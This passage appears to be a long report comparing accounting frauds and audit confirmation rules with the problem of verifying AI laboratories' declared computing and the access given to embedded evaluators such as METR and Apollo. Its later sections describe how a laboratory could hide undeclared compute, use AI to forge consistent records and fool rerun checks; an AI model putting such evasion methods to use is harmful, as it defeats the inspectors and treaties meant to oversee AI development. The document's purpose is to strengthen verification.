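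In *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2023) made an estimate that didn't rely on Andersen. They trained statistical models on companies that regulators had punished and used them to look for similar companies. They estimated that 22.3% of listed American companies were misreporting in an average year in a way that regulators could punish. The average violation lasted 3.1 years, so about 7.2% of companies would start one each year (22.3% divided by 3.1). Regulators eventually punished only 3.5% of those violations.

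Given one company that regulators punished and one that they did not, their model would rank the punished one as more suspicious only 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, modeled how chief executives weigh the gains from false profits against the risk of getting caught. According to Dyck and colleagues, she found that 73% of chief executives manipulated their accounts and that only 6% of the manipulation came to light.

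The figures of 33%, 6% and 3.5% conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. A chief executive who slightly overstates profits counts in the broader estimates but might never face a lawsuit, and many frauds become public without a regulator punishing anyone. Frauds on the scale of these five are probably easier to find than most of what the researchers counted. It seems safe to say that a large share of false accounting stays hidden, but not to give a single figure for that share.

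### What the missing frauds could change

These five cases could overstate or understate how long such frauds usually last. They are famous, so they probably lasted longer than most detected frauds. But the table cannot include frauds that nobody ever caught, because they have no end date, and the best forgeries may be among them.

The missing cases could also change how useful warnings and outside sources appear. A company might invent a small amount of cash in a bad year and replace it with real profits later, without anyone ever asking its bank for the true records. A warning doesn't always lead anyone to ask, either. Dyck and colleagues note that the SEC failed to act on six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff, the New York fund manager who ran one of the largest investment frauds ever found.

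The five companies were also vulnerable because they claimed money or business they did not have, and sooner or later somebody wanted to be paid. Hiding a loss can be easier to sustain if the company has a real business to pay its bills. The Japanese company Olympus hid a $730 million loss from 1990 for about 20 years, using accounting tricks and overpriced purchases of other companies. That is longer than any of the five can be shown to have lasted. Olympus was also eventually found out, so it doesn't show how long an undiscovered fraud can last.

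## Which audit rules changed and whether they would have caught these frauds

People outside each company could have exposed its fraud if an auditor had asked them, so one remedy is to require auditors to ask. American accountants wrote a narrow rule of this kind after Equity Funding, and Germany changed its audit law after Wirecard. But auditors of listed American companies had no general duty to ask banks about a company's cash until 2025, more than 50 years after Equity Funding collapsed.

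### Writing to policyholders after Equity Funding

Before the Equity Funding fraud, auditors of life insurers rarely wrote to policyholders. The committee that studied the fraud wanted clearer advice on when auditors should do so, and the AICPA provided it in *Confirmation of Insurance Policies in Force* (1978). It lists six circumstances in which auditors should ordinarily write to policyholders, and at least four would have applied to Equity Funding Life.

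| When to write to policyholders | Equity Funding Life |
|---|---|
| The company has weak controls over its list of policies | Yes. The committee found very weak controls at Equity Funding |
| The amount of insurance shows odd, unexplained changes | Probably. It grew by 45% in 1972 |
| The auditor cannot match new policies to premiums received | Yes. The parent company settled premiums in lump sums |
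| Much of the business comes from a related company that the auditor does not examine | Yes, until 1972 |
| Products or commissions tempt salesmen to invent policies | Unclear. Head office did the inventing |
| Reinsurance can greatly increase profit or cash | Yes. Each false policy brought in cash |

Any one of these would have been enough, and an auditor who still didn't write might have had to justify the decision.

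The statement has no guidance on how to get policyholders' addresses, so Equity Funding could have tried using the friends' addresses it used for the loan letters. This would have been harder with policies, because most of the loan letters could go to real borrowers, while the false policies had no real holders. About two thirds of the insurance was false, so if the auditors had sent letters to 2,000 policyholders, the company would have had to fake roughly 1,300 replies.

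The rule would probably have worked, but it applied only to life insurers' accounts for periods ending on or after December 31, 1978. It therefore did not cover the audit of a carpet-cleaning company that claimed to repair flooded buildings.

The committee's other concern was dealings between related companies, which it left to an AICPA group already studying them. Rules on related companies help only if the auditor knows which companies are related. Ernst & Whinney's partner signed a letter that described two of Minkow's shell companies as unaffiliated.

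### What Germany changed after Wirecard

Germany passed the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act, known by its German initials FISG, in 2021. The law left the methods of checking a bank balance to the profession's own standards. Its main changes for auditors and the regulator were:

- **Rotation.** A listed company must change its audit firm after ten years. It could previously keep the same firm for up to 20 years if it put the work out to tender halfway through.
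- **Damages.** An audit firm's maximum liability to a listed client for ordinary negligence rose from €4 million to €16 million. For gross negligence there is no longer a limit.
- **Supervision.** In January 2022 BaFin took over the examination of suspicious accounts from a private panel. It can now question outsiders, order forensic audits and, with a court's permission, search offices.

EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade, so the ten-year limit would have brought in a new firm only around the time the fraud collapsed. Parmalat's forced change of auditor in 1999 is a better test of rotation. The old auditor kept Bonlat, where the false assets were, and more than four years passed before the new one refused to approve the accounts. Rotation seems to help somewhat, and would help more if the old firm had to give up the subsidiaries too.

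The higher damages give auditors a stronger reason to be careful, though €16 million is less than 1% of the money missing at Wirecard.

BaFin's new powers address a real weakness. In February 2019 it asked the private panel to examine Wirecard's accounts, and the panel had not finished when the company collapsed 16 months later. But BaFin was also taking action against Wirecard's critics that spring, which suggests it trusted the company and probably would not have searched its offices. It also could not have ordered a bank in Manila to answer, though it could have asked the Philippine central bank, which gave a first answer within days in June 2020.

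### The American rule on cash

The previous American standard on confirmations dated from 1991, and the PCAOB took it over in 2003, according to IAS Plus' *PCAOB AS 2310*. Under it, auditors normally had to write to a company's customers about what they owed but could decide whether to write to its banks.

In 2010 the PCAOB proposed making bank confirmations compulsory, but it did not adopt the proposal. CPA Academy's *To Confirm or Not to Confirm*, an advertisement for an accountants' course, criticized the proposal for ignoring risk, because auditors would have had to write to banks even where a false balance seemed unlikely. That is a reasonable objection on grounds of cost, but Satyam had a fine reputation and had not looked risky either.

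The SEC approved the replacement, AS 2310, in December 2023. For companies whose financial year ends in December, it first applied to the audit of 2025, which auditors finished in 2026. Inspectors have had little time to check whether auditors follow it.

When a third party holds a company's cash, the PCAOB now requires auditors to get confirmation from the holder or look directly at the holder's own records. Auditors must control the whole confirmation process, and a spoken answer alone does not count as a reply. If an auditor sees a serious risk that the cash figure is false and uses neither method, the auditor must tell the board's audit committee.

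The table applies these requirements to one false item from each fraud, as if the standard had been in force everywhere at the time.

| False item | Requirement that matters most | Would it have exposed the item? |
|---|---|---|
| Equity Funding's bonds in Chicago | Check that the request has the right address | Yes |
| ZZZZ Best's repair income | Ask the customer directly | No. Padgett would have confirmed it |
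| Parmalat's account at Bank of America | Send the request to the bank yourself | Yes, if the auditors wanted a true answer |
| Satyam's deposits | Ask the bank to resend any reply that went to the company | Yes |
| Wirecard's trustee accounts before 2020 | Ask an outsider who knows the balance | Perhaps not |

It is doubtful that the rule would have caught Wirecard, because the company's trustee was an outsider who supposedly knew the balance. An auditor could write to the trustee, receive a reply directly and appear to have followed the rule. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider anything they know about a respondent's motives or bias, but it does not explicitly tell them to contact the bank rather than rely on a trustee.

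The standard is weaker on hidden debts. Auditors must consider asking a bank about loans and guarantees, but they may decide against it. Bank of America would have had to report that Bonlat had no account, but the auditors might never have asked another bank about a loan that Parmalat had left out.

The rules also make a large exception for money that customers owe. If past experience suggests that customers will not reply, auditors can skip the letters and look at other evidence, such as contracts, shipping papers and later payments. They may get these papers from the company if the papers originally came from outside it. Satyam's auditors got almost no replies from customers, and they gave up on letters and relied on the forged bank statements. Under this exception, they could have used the lack of replies to justify doing so.

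### How electronic confirmation works

Many auditors no longer post letters to banks. They use an online service that passes the question to the bank and the answer back. The details vary, but a typical exchange goes like this:

1. Before any audit, the service checks that the bank and the audit firm are genuine, and registers the department at the bank that answers auditors.
2. The auditor picks the bank from the service's list and enters the account to ask about.
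3. The company gives its permission online.
4. The service sends the question to the registered department.
5. The bank enters its answer, which the auditor reads on the service's website.

This kind of confirmation uses no letter that a company could forge, and the company does not supply the address for the auditor's request. The request would never have reached the office Equity Funding rented in Chicago, and Parmalat could not have forged the reply with a scanner.

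At Peregrine Financial, a futures broker in Iowa, a fraud that had lasted for years collapsed within days after the industry's regulator insisted on electronic confirmation in July 2012. More than $200 million was missing. The founder, Russell Wasendorf, wrote in a signed confession that he had opened a post office box in his bank's name to intercept letters from auditors and regulators, and had sent back forged replies.

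But a confirmation service can only verify a respondent's identity. Padgett ran Interstate Appraisal Services, which was a real company, so he could have registered it and confirmed every invented repair job. Wirecard's trustee could have done the same. A bribed bank employee could still give a false answer, although the company would have to find one in the department that handles confirmations instead of at a branch of its choice.

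A company can also claim to keep its money at a bank that does not use the service, so the auditor has to request confirmation by letter. A forger who knows that the auditor prefers electronic confirmation has a reason to pick such a bank.

The PCAOB allows these services, but the auditor must first find out how the service prevents anyone from intercepting or changing messages, and whether those protections work. The auditor must also check whether the audited company could override them, for instance because it owns part of the service. If it could, the auditor may not use the service.

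### Imitation email addresses

Three American lending cases from 2025 can be used to test these rules against newer fraud methods. The borrowers were private companies, so the PCAOB's standard probably did not govern the checks on them, but the same methods would work against an auditor of a listed company.

Bankim Brahmbhatt owned two telecom businesses, Broadband Telecom and Bridgevoice. Companies linked to him borrowed against money that large phone companies supposedly owed them. In August 2025 an agent for the lenders, which included the investment company BlackRock's HPS, sued him in New York for more than $500 million. The lenders claim that many of the phone companies' debts, and perhaps all, did not exist, according to Nicholson in *BlackRock’s HPS Among Lenders Suing Telecom Exec for Alleged $500M Fraud*.

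According to the lawsuit, emails confirming more than $26 million of the debts came from domains that imitated those of real phone companies. One used belgacomics.com to pose as BICS, a Belgian company whose real domain is bics.com. The fake domain was plausible because BICS was once called Belgacom International Carrier Services. A Belgian phone company called it a "confirmed fraud attempt".

According to NE Herald's *From NY to Mauritius*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, HPS began lending in September 2020, and the accounting firm Deloitte checked some customers at random at the start. Another firm, CBIZ, later did annual audits. In July 2025 an HPS employee noticed something odd about the email domains.

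The imitation domain served the same purpose as Equity Funding's Chicago office, but cost only as much as a domain name. The PCAOB's warning about replies from an unexpected address would not have helped if the auditor had sent the request to the imitation domain, because the reply would have come from the same address. The auditor has to find the customer's domain independently, as with a bank's postal address. Public records also show a domain's first registration date, which the borrower cannot change. A two-year-old domain would be suspicious for a phone company that has been in business for decades.

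Brahmbhatt disputes the fraud allegations, according to The American Bazaar. Nicholson reports that the FBI has opened a criminal investigation. The account above is the lenders' side of a lawsuit, not a court's finding.

### The same loan pledged twice

Tricolor sold used cars to people with poor credit and lent them the money to buy. It borrowed from banks and investors, pledging the car loans as collateral. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that by August 2025 the company had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only $1.4 billion (*CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto*, 2025). Prosecutors say the gap came partly from pledging the same loans to more than one lender and partly from changing the data on nearly worthless loans to make them look acceptable.

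Confirming loans with borrowers does little to detect double pledging. Suppose a company pledges the same 10,000 car loans to two lenders. Each lender picks 100 loans at random and writes to the borrowers, who truthfully confirm that they owe the money. Neither lender learns from these replies that the other has a claim on the same loans.

The lenders would not do much better by comparing their samples, which would have one loan in common on average and none about 37% of the time. If they compared their full lists, they would find all 10,000 duplicates. Every car has its own identification number, so a computer could do this in seconds. Competing lenders may not want to show each other their lists, but they could have a neutral firm compare them.

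The borrower's auditor could also do this by asking each lender for a list of the loans it holds as security. The PCAOB includes pledged assets among the things auditors can test through confirmation.

Prosecutors also quote a secretly recorded call of August 17, 2025, when lenders were already asking questions. Daniel Chu, Tricolor's founder, suggested blaming faults in the loan data on an invented policy of letting customers pay late. He said it would be a problem if an auditor came and said "pull this up on your screen", and Jerome Kollar, the chief financial officer, agreed. If the recording is accurate, they were less afraid of another request for documents than of an auditor watching them open the record. A request for documents leaves time to forge them, as Equity Funding's staff did when they took a day to produce a file.

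Kollar and a finance director, Ameryn Seibold, pleaded guilty in December 2025, as did the chief operating officer, David Goodgame, in June 2026. Chu pleaded not guilty to an expanded indictment that June, and his lawyers argue that Kollar has every reason to implicate him, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Revives Rare 'Financial Kingpin' Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder* (2026). The judge kept the trial date of October 19, 2026, but asked both sides to reserve February 1, 2027, in case he allowed a delay. The SEC sued Chu, Kollar and Seibold for fraud in August (*Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold*, 2026). The guilty pleas are strong evidence of fraud at Tricolor, but they do not prove what Chu did.

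### False invoices at First Brands

First Brands, a car parts maker, filed for bankruptcy in September 2025 with $12 million in its bank accounts and more than $9 billion of liabilities. It had raised much of its money by selling its customers' unpaid invoices to finance companies. The same prosecutors allege in *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (2026) that staff invented some of these invoices, inflated others and used some more than once.

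Asking customers to confirm their invoices would have exposed any that were invented or inflated, as long as the customers were independent and the finance company found their addresses itself. Checking for later payments could have missed the fraud. Prosecutors say that First Brands' founder, Patrick James, borrowed money through other companies he owned and passed it through a separate collections company, so that it reached First Brands looking like payments from customers. Genuine bank statements would have shown the money arriving, as they did at ZZZZ Best. Yet looking for later payments is one of the checks the PCAOB suggests when customers don't answer an auditor's letters.

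Prosecutors also allege that staff kept "bridge" files, which set the true accounts beside the false ones. People who run a large fraud need to know the real figures, so an inspector with access to the company's computers may find a record of them.

Peter Brumbergs, a former First Brands finance executive, pleaded guilty and told the judge that he had known some invoices were false and that the company had hidden earlier pledges from some lenders, according to Transport Topics' *Ex-First Brands Finance Exec Details Fraud in Guilty Plea*. Stephen Graham, the former chief financial officer, pleaded guilty in March 2026 and will testify against James and his brother Edward, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Ex-CFO Pleads Guilty, Turns on James Brothers* (2026). The brothers have pleaded not guilty. They will stand trial in 2027, according to Truck Parts & Service's *Judge balks at First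 Brands Chapter 11 reorganization approval*.

### Weak rules or weak application

Accountants have long argued that the procedures are sound and that auditors sometimes apply them badly. The AICPA committee took this view of Equity Funding in 1975. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American firms that audit listed companies, made a similar point when the PCAOB proposed its new standard, writing that confirmation may provide reliable evidence "when properly designed and executed by the auditor" (CAQ, 2023).

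Equity Funding's mail drop and Satyam's bank letters support this argument. According to the committee, looking up the Chicago bank's address in the Equity Funding case was already normal practice in 1972. At Satyam, Price Waterhouse didn't follow its own audit plan. The argument is weaker for cash in general, because until 2025 American rules let auditors decide whether to confirm it with the bank. It also doesn't cover shell customers, as the committee conceded.

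Critics answer that better procedures will not help while the company pays its auditor, because an auditor who wants to keep a client will find reasons to accept its evidence. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who expose a fraud often lose the client, which gives this argument some support. Taking the choice of auditor away from companies is an old idea. The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, which the AICPA appointed and mostly funded, included a section on moving audits to the public sector in its *Report, Conclusions, and Recommendations* (1978).

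The lending cases suggest that changing who pays the auditor would not be enough. The lenders had hundreds of millions of dollars of their own at stake, yet if their allegations are true, they accepted false records for years. A lender's employee did eventually notice the email domains, so having money at risk may have helped.

Lenders can also earn money by not checking closely. Investors who bought securities backed by Tricolor's loans sued three banks that helped sell the securities, claiming that the banks ignored signs of fraud because of the fees. A judge dismissed the case but had not yet explained why when the National Law Review reported the dismissal in July 2026.

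A fixed duty to ask helps with both problems. A careless auditor is less likely to skip a compulsory step, and one afraid of losing a client can say that any other firm would have to send the same letter. No such rule covered visits to ZZZZ Best's repair sites, and Minkow could have pointed that out to any auditor who wanted to go. American auditors now have a fixed duty to ask about cash, but the exception for money that customers owe still lets them decide that asking is not worth the trouble.

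## Which lessons carry over to an AI laboratory's records

The debts that Equity Funding and Parmalat kept off their books are a better guide for AI than the assets they invented, because a laboratory breaking a limit on AI research would mainly leave things out of its declaration. An auditor who doubts a company's cash can write to its bank, but an inspector who suspects that a laboratory has omitted work may not know whom to write to, since the declaration wouldn't name anyone who knew about that work.

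### What an inspector would see

Proposals for checking AI agreements focus mostly on compute, the amount of calculation that AI chips do, because training the strongest models takes thousands of chips for months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors must check that the declared uses of chips follow the rules and also run a completeness test, which checks that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers.

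The inspector would work from records like these:

| Record | Who would normally write it | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of chips and their uses | The laboratory | The other records |
| Job log, showing what ran on which chips and when | The laboratory, or a cloud provider that rents it the chips | Running part of a job again |
| Chip inventory | The laboratory or the data center's owner | Counting the chips; the seller's records |
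| Power readings inside the building | The data center's owner | The power company's own meter |
| Readings from monitoring devices attached to the chips | Whoever built and installed the devices | An examination of the devices by both sides |

A laboratory that owns its data center would control the first four records, so their agreement would be weak evidence. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could go beyond them. In outline:

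1. Inspectors visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that the chips stay there.
2. They set aside sites that could not support a large training run.
3. At the other sites, they check the job log, for example by running some of the jobs again in a data center that both sides trust.
4. They add up the chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) that remain unexplained. If too few remain for a forbidden training run, the site passes.

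Much of this does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they describe need years of research, and they call a data center that both sides trust "a tall order". Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checking, three of which use hardware: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. They expect that someone could get around the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress. One unsolved problem is predicting how much power a truthfully reported computing job should use.

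The other three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues also cover only the use of thousands of chips over several months. Checking an agreement that banned a particular kind of small experiment would require other evidence.

### Inventing and hiding

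A company that falsely claims to hold an asset usually has to say where the asset is, so one honest custodian can refute the claim. Parmalat, for example, claimed to have cash at Bank of America, so its auditors knew which bank could disprove it.

If a laboratory leaves a data center out of its declaration, the declaration names nobody whom an inspector could ask about it. Checking more of the listed sites won't reveal the missing one, even if the inspector visits them all and finds every chip count correct. Auditors have the same difficulty finding debts that a company has left out of its accounts.

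The lessons about invented items still apply inside a declared data center, because a laboratory that hides work there has to invent other work to cover it. The center's chips have a fixed number of hours in a month, so any work missing from the job log leaves a gap. If the laboratory filled the gap with a false entry, it would be inventing a job, as ZZZZ Best invented repair jobs, and an inspector could test the entry by asking to run the job again. The lessons don't carry over to chips the inspector doesn't know about, because work done on them leaves no gap in any log.

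This is one reason to count chips from the factory onward. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. They expect hidden sites to be hard to spot, and they note that many sites could work together on one training run. The supply chain for AI chips, however, is narrow enough to watch.

### Who would notice a gap

Equity Funding's lender noticed that its loan was missing from the published accounts because it could compare them with its own record. Parmalat's creditors had records too, but a lender that saw only Parmalat's total debt could not tell whether the total included its own loan. So an outsider needs enough detail to recognize its own item in the records.

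For an AI laboratory, the outsiders would be its suppliers:

| Outsider | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker or seller | How many chips it sold to the laboratory, and where it sent them | What happened to them later |
| Cloud provider | How many chips the laboratory rented, and for how long | What the laboratory owns or rents elsewhere |
| Power company | How much electricity each site used | What the electricity was for |

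An inspector could send each supplier a blank request, as auditors can with a bank, asking what it has supplied to the laboratory and where. The supplier would answer from its own books, without seeing the laboratory's declaration. If a chip maker reported more chips than the laboratory had declared, the inspector would know how many chips to ask about.

The difference might have an innocent cause, such as the laboratory reselling some chips or a shipment still sitting in a warehouse. As with Satyam's bank letters, the inspector should first record the mismatch, then get the explanation from someone other than the laboratory, such as the company that supposedly bought the chips.

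There are so few makers of advanced AI chips that an inspector could write to all of them in an afternoon, while an auditor looking for hidden debts might have to write to thousands of possible creditors. Resellers and cloud providers make the inspector's list longer, but each maker's records should show which companies it sold to, so the inspector can write to those companies too.

An outside record adds nothing if the company being checked supplied the information in it. The AICPA committee found that Equity Funding Life had paid state taxes on the premiums from its false policies. An auditor who compared the policies with the tax records would have found that they agreed, because the company had supplied both. A government register of data centers has the same weakness if the laboratories fill it in themselves. The power company's meter readings are better evidence, because the power company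 measures the electricity in order to charge for it.

Suppliers also have reasons to keep quiet about a good customer. Krivda, who worked for a real carpet business, lied to help ZZZZ Best. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring suppliers to answer and punishing false answers.

### What secrecy would cost

Laboratories do not want competitors to know how many chips they have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute among the information that it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. (Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude models.)

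An inspector who asks suppliers one at a time reveals little to them. A chip maker already knows what it sold and would learn only that an inspector was checking. The inspector would compare the answers in private.

But an inspector can privately question only the outsiders who come to mind. Equity Funding's lender could come forward without being asked. If a declaration is secret, a builder who worked on an unlisted site can't know that the site is missing from it.

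Publishing the whole declaration would reveal a great deal to rivals and might help thieves or saboteurs. A list of sites and their rough sizes, with nothing about what the chips were doing, would reveal less and still let a builder or a neighbor notice if a site was missing. Large data centers are hard to hide from people who live nearby, so their addresses may not be very secret. Governments would probably still insist on leaving out military sites, and an inspector would need another way to check those.

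### No unpaid bill to force the truth out

Demands for payment helped end some of the frauds, but a laboratory with real customers could pay for undeclared work out of its real income. It would be more like Olympus in this respect, so survival times like Wirecard's may underestimate how long an AI laboratory could keep such work hidden.

Inspectors cannot rely on a missed bond payment to expose undeclared computing, but it does have running costs. Every month the chips use electricity, some of them break, and staff have to look after them. Each of these leaves new records with outsiders, so inspectors who come back regularly get repeated chances to find those records.

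An unexpectedly good model might also suggest that a laboratory had used more compute than it declared, but the evidence would be weak, because better methods can improve a model without extra chips. Progress is also hard to measure, even from inside a company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 estimating how much faster the company's models were improving than before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measurement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. If people with access to the company's internal data are that uncertain about its speed, an outsider could hardly infer a hidden data center from a good model.

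### When the government is on the laboratory's side

Both reports on AI agreements assume that the violator may be a government, or a laboratory that a government supports. None of the five companies had that kind of help. The closest example was BaFin's action against Wirecard's critics, but BaFin apparently believed the company.

A government could also instruct several outsiders to give the same false answer. If the chip seller, the cloud provider and the power company all operate in the laboratory's country, three matching answers from them might be little better evidence than one, as with ZZZZ Best's records.

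The inspector can sort sources by which government could give them orders, and insist on some from outside the country. Foreign chip makers and foreign suppliers of data center equipment are the obvious ones. Chips that a country designs and makes itself would leave fewer foreign records, so for those the inspector would depend more on physical counts, whistleblowers, and other countries' intelligence agencies.

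This difficulty mostly disappears if the limit on research is a national law that the government sincerely wants to enforce. The government is then the inspector, and its power over local suppliers is an advantage.

A government can also refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest treating the refusal itself as a violation, and note that inspectors checking for nuclear weapons programs can presume that a country that won't cooperate has something to hide. Ranger's accountants had no such rule when Equity Funding turned them away.

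### Cheap and consistent records

Equity Funding's forgers never finished forging their paper files. An AI system could now write thousands of consistent files in an afternoon, so an inspector can no longer take consistency as a sign that somebody did the work the files describe.

AI can easily write plausible records, such as a log of a training run, but it cannot make a chip maker's sales ledger agree with them or change the number of chips in a room. Rerunning part of a declared job is a stronger test than reading its records, because the calculation has to produce the declared result. However, Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data made to fool this test is an open problem.

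Inspectors can use AI too, so they don't have to rely on a sample. An inspector with the whole job log could have software compare every entry with all the other records and pass anything unusual to people for review. This would catch carelessly falsified records, but not sites missing from the log.

AI cannot erase the memories of the people involved. A large undeclared project would need engineers, technicians and managers, and the exposure of Equity Funding's fraud began with one fired employee. Baker and colleagues warn that whistleblower programs depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If a laboratory gave much of the work to AI systems, fewer people would know about the project, so this source of evidence may weaken over time.

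### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An inspector inside a laboratory can talk to those people. In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies began letting outsiders in. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the passage and disagrees with it.

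The next month, Anthropic gave six people from METR this access, along with company computers and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions but can require redactions.

METR's first results show how inside access can reveal details missing from a company's public statements. In August, Anthropic had reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says a private version of the same report was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and adding that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97.

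The two versions do not contradict each other, but the public one would have left a reader more confident. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but also concluded that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Ernst & Whinney had kept its doubts about ZZZZ Best from the public.

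The redactions are the weak point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says in its first paragraph that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to list what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. KPMG's report on Wirecard was less clear about what was missing.

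Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to see enough evidence to judge the conclusions for themselves. Here they have to trust METR's conclusions as well as its honesty.

Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, also thinks most companies' statements about safety are too vague to verify. This limits the comparison with accounting. Bank balances and chip counts are numbers, but nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Auditors' methods therefore fit a declaration of compute much better than a claim that a model is safe.

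### OpenAI's narrower terms

On November 16, OpenAI announced its own program with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers the scope of the work, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, and many safety researchers said the program fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

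Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce's staff spend six weeks inside OpenAI. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under a rule quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what employees say in interviews only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

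These terms resemble some of the limits that auditors accepted in the frauds, with one important improvement:

| What auditors accepted | Similar term at OpenAI | What is better now |
|---|---|---|
| Ernst & Whinney's partner agreed not to contact outsiders about the Sacramento building | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say | Apollo can talk to staff, and can say publicly if OpenAI refuses to attest |
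| Levin would not let accountants write to policyholders | OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access | Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
| Equity Funding made the list that auditors picked from | METR studies one training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind | METR sets its own priorities within that run |

The right to report a refusal is valuable. Ranger's accountants could have warned other reinsurers by publishing Levin's refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

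*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. Other researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, EconoTimes, 2026). Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, but they learned of the disagreement within weeks, whereas ZZZZ Best's investors learned about Minkow's letter only after the company had collapsed.

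OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use. It would be a poor rule for an inspector who had found an undeclared data center, because the laboratory could use the delay to forge records, as Equity Funding's staff did with missing files. An inspection agreement could allow time for repairs and still require the inspector to report the finding at once to the other governments.

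### How far the bank comparison goes

A bank cannot dismiss its government examiners, but Gyges objects that METR's authority over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to. Gyges also objects that METR is too small for the job and that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR disclosed these ties itself, and an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

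Anthropic does not pay METR, which gives METR an advantage over the auditors in the five frauds, who were paid by the companies they audited. But METR could lose its access after a harsh report, as an auditor can lose a client. Some other evaluators have closer ties to AI companies. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators and no standard for what they may see. A law or treaty could settle both, and could stop a laboratory from ending an inspection it disliked.

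Even with a bank examiner's powers, a team inside the building would mostly see what the laboratory keeps there. The state examiners in Equity Funding's offices learned the truth about its bonds only when they went to the bank. METR and the other groups are also there mainly to study models and risks, not to check that a list of data centers is complete. To check the list, someone inside could ask engineers which sites they use while a colleague outside collected lists from the suppliers. Neither should show the laboratory the other's answers until both had finished.

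## A worked check of a laboratory's declared computing

The laboratory, its declaration and its electricity bill are invented for this example. The laboratory has signed an agreement that bans large training runs without approval. It declares one site with 10,000 AI chips, all Nvidia H100s, and says they were in use 60% of the time over a three-month period of 2,190 hours. An inspector has to judge whether the declaration is true.

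The chip figures come from published measurements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on the same kinds of checks: declarations of what the chips ran, power measurements, and reruns of declared work.

### Three records with one controller

Over the quarter, 10,000 chips provide 21.9 million chip-hours. The laboratory has therefore declared about 13.1 million in use and 8.8 million idle, and three of its own records agree with these figures.

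| Record | What it shows | Who can decide its contents |
|---|---|---|
| Job log | 13.1 million chip-hours of permitted work | The laboratory |
| Scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips | The same jobs at the same times | The laboratory |
| Internal meter on the chips' power supply | The electricity that 60% use would need | The laboratory |
| Power company's bill | Not yet known | The power company |

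The laboratory probably made the job log from the scheduler's data, so those two would agree even if both were wrong. Falsifying the meter readings would take separate work, but the same managers could order it. Because the laboratory controls all three records, together they are little better evidence than one would be, as with the papers for ZZZZ Best's repair jobs.

The inspector writes to the power company, at an address from a public register, and asks for hourly readings from every supply line to the site. The letter does not mention the laboratory's figures. The readings total 28.4 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 28.4 million kilowatt-hours, for the quarter.

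### How much electricity 60% use should take

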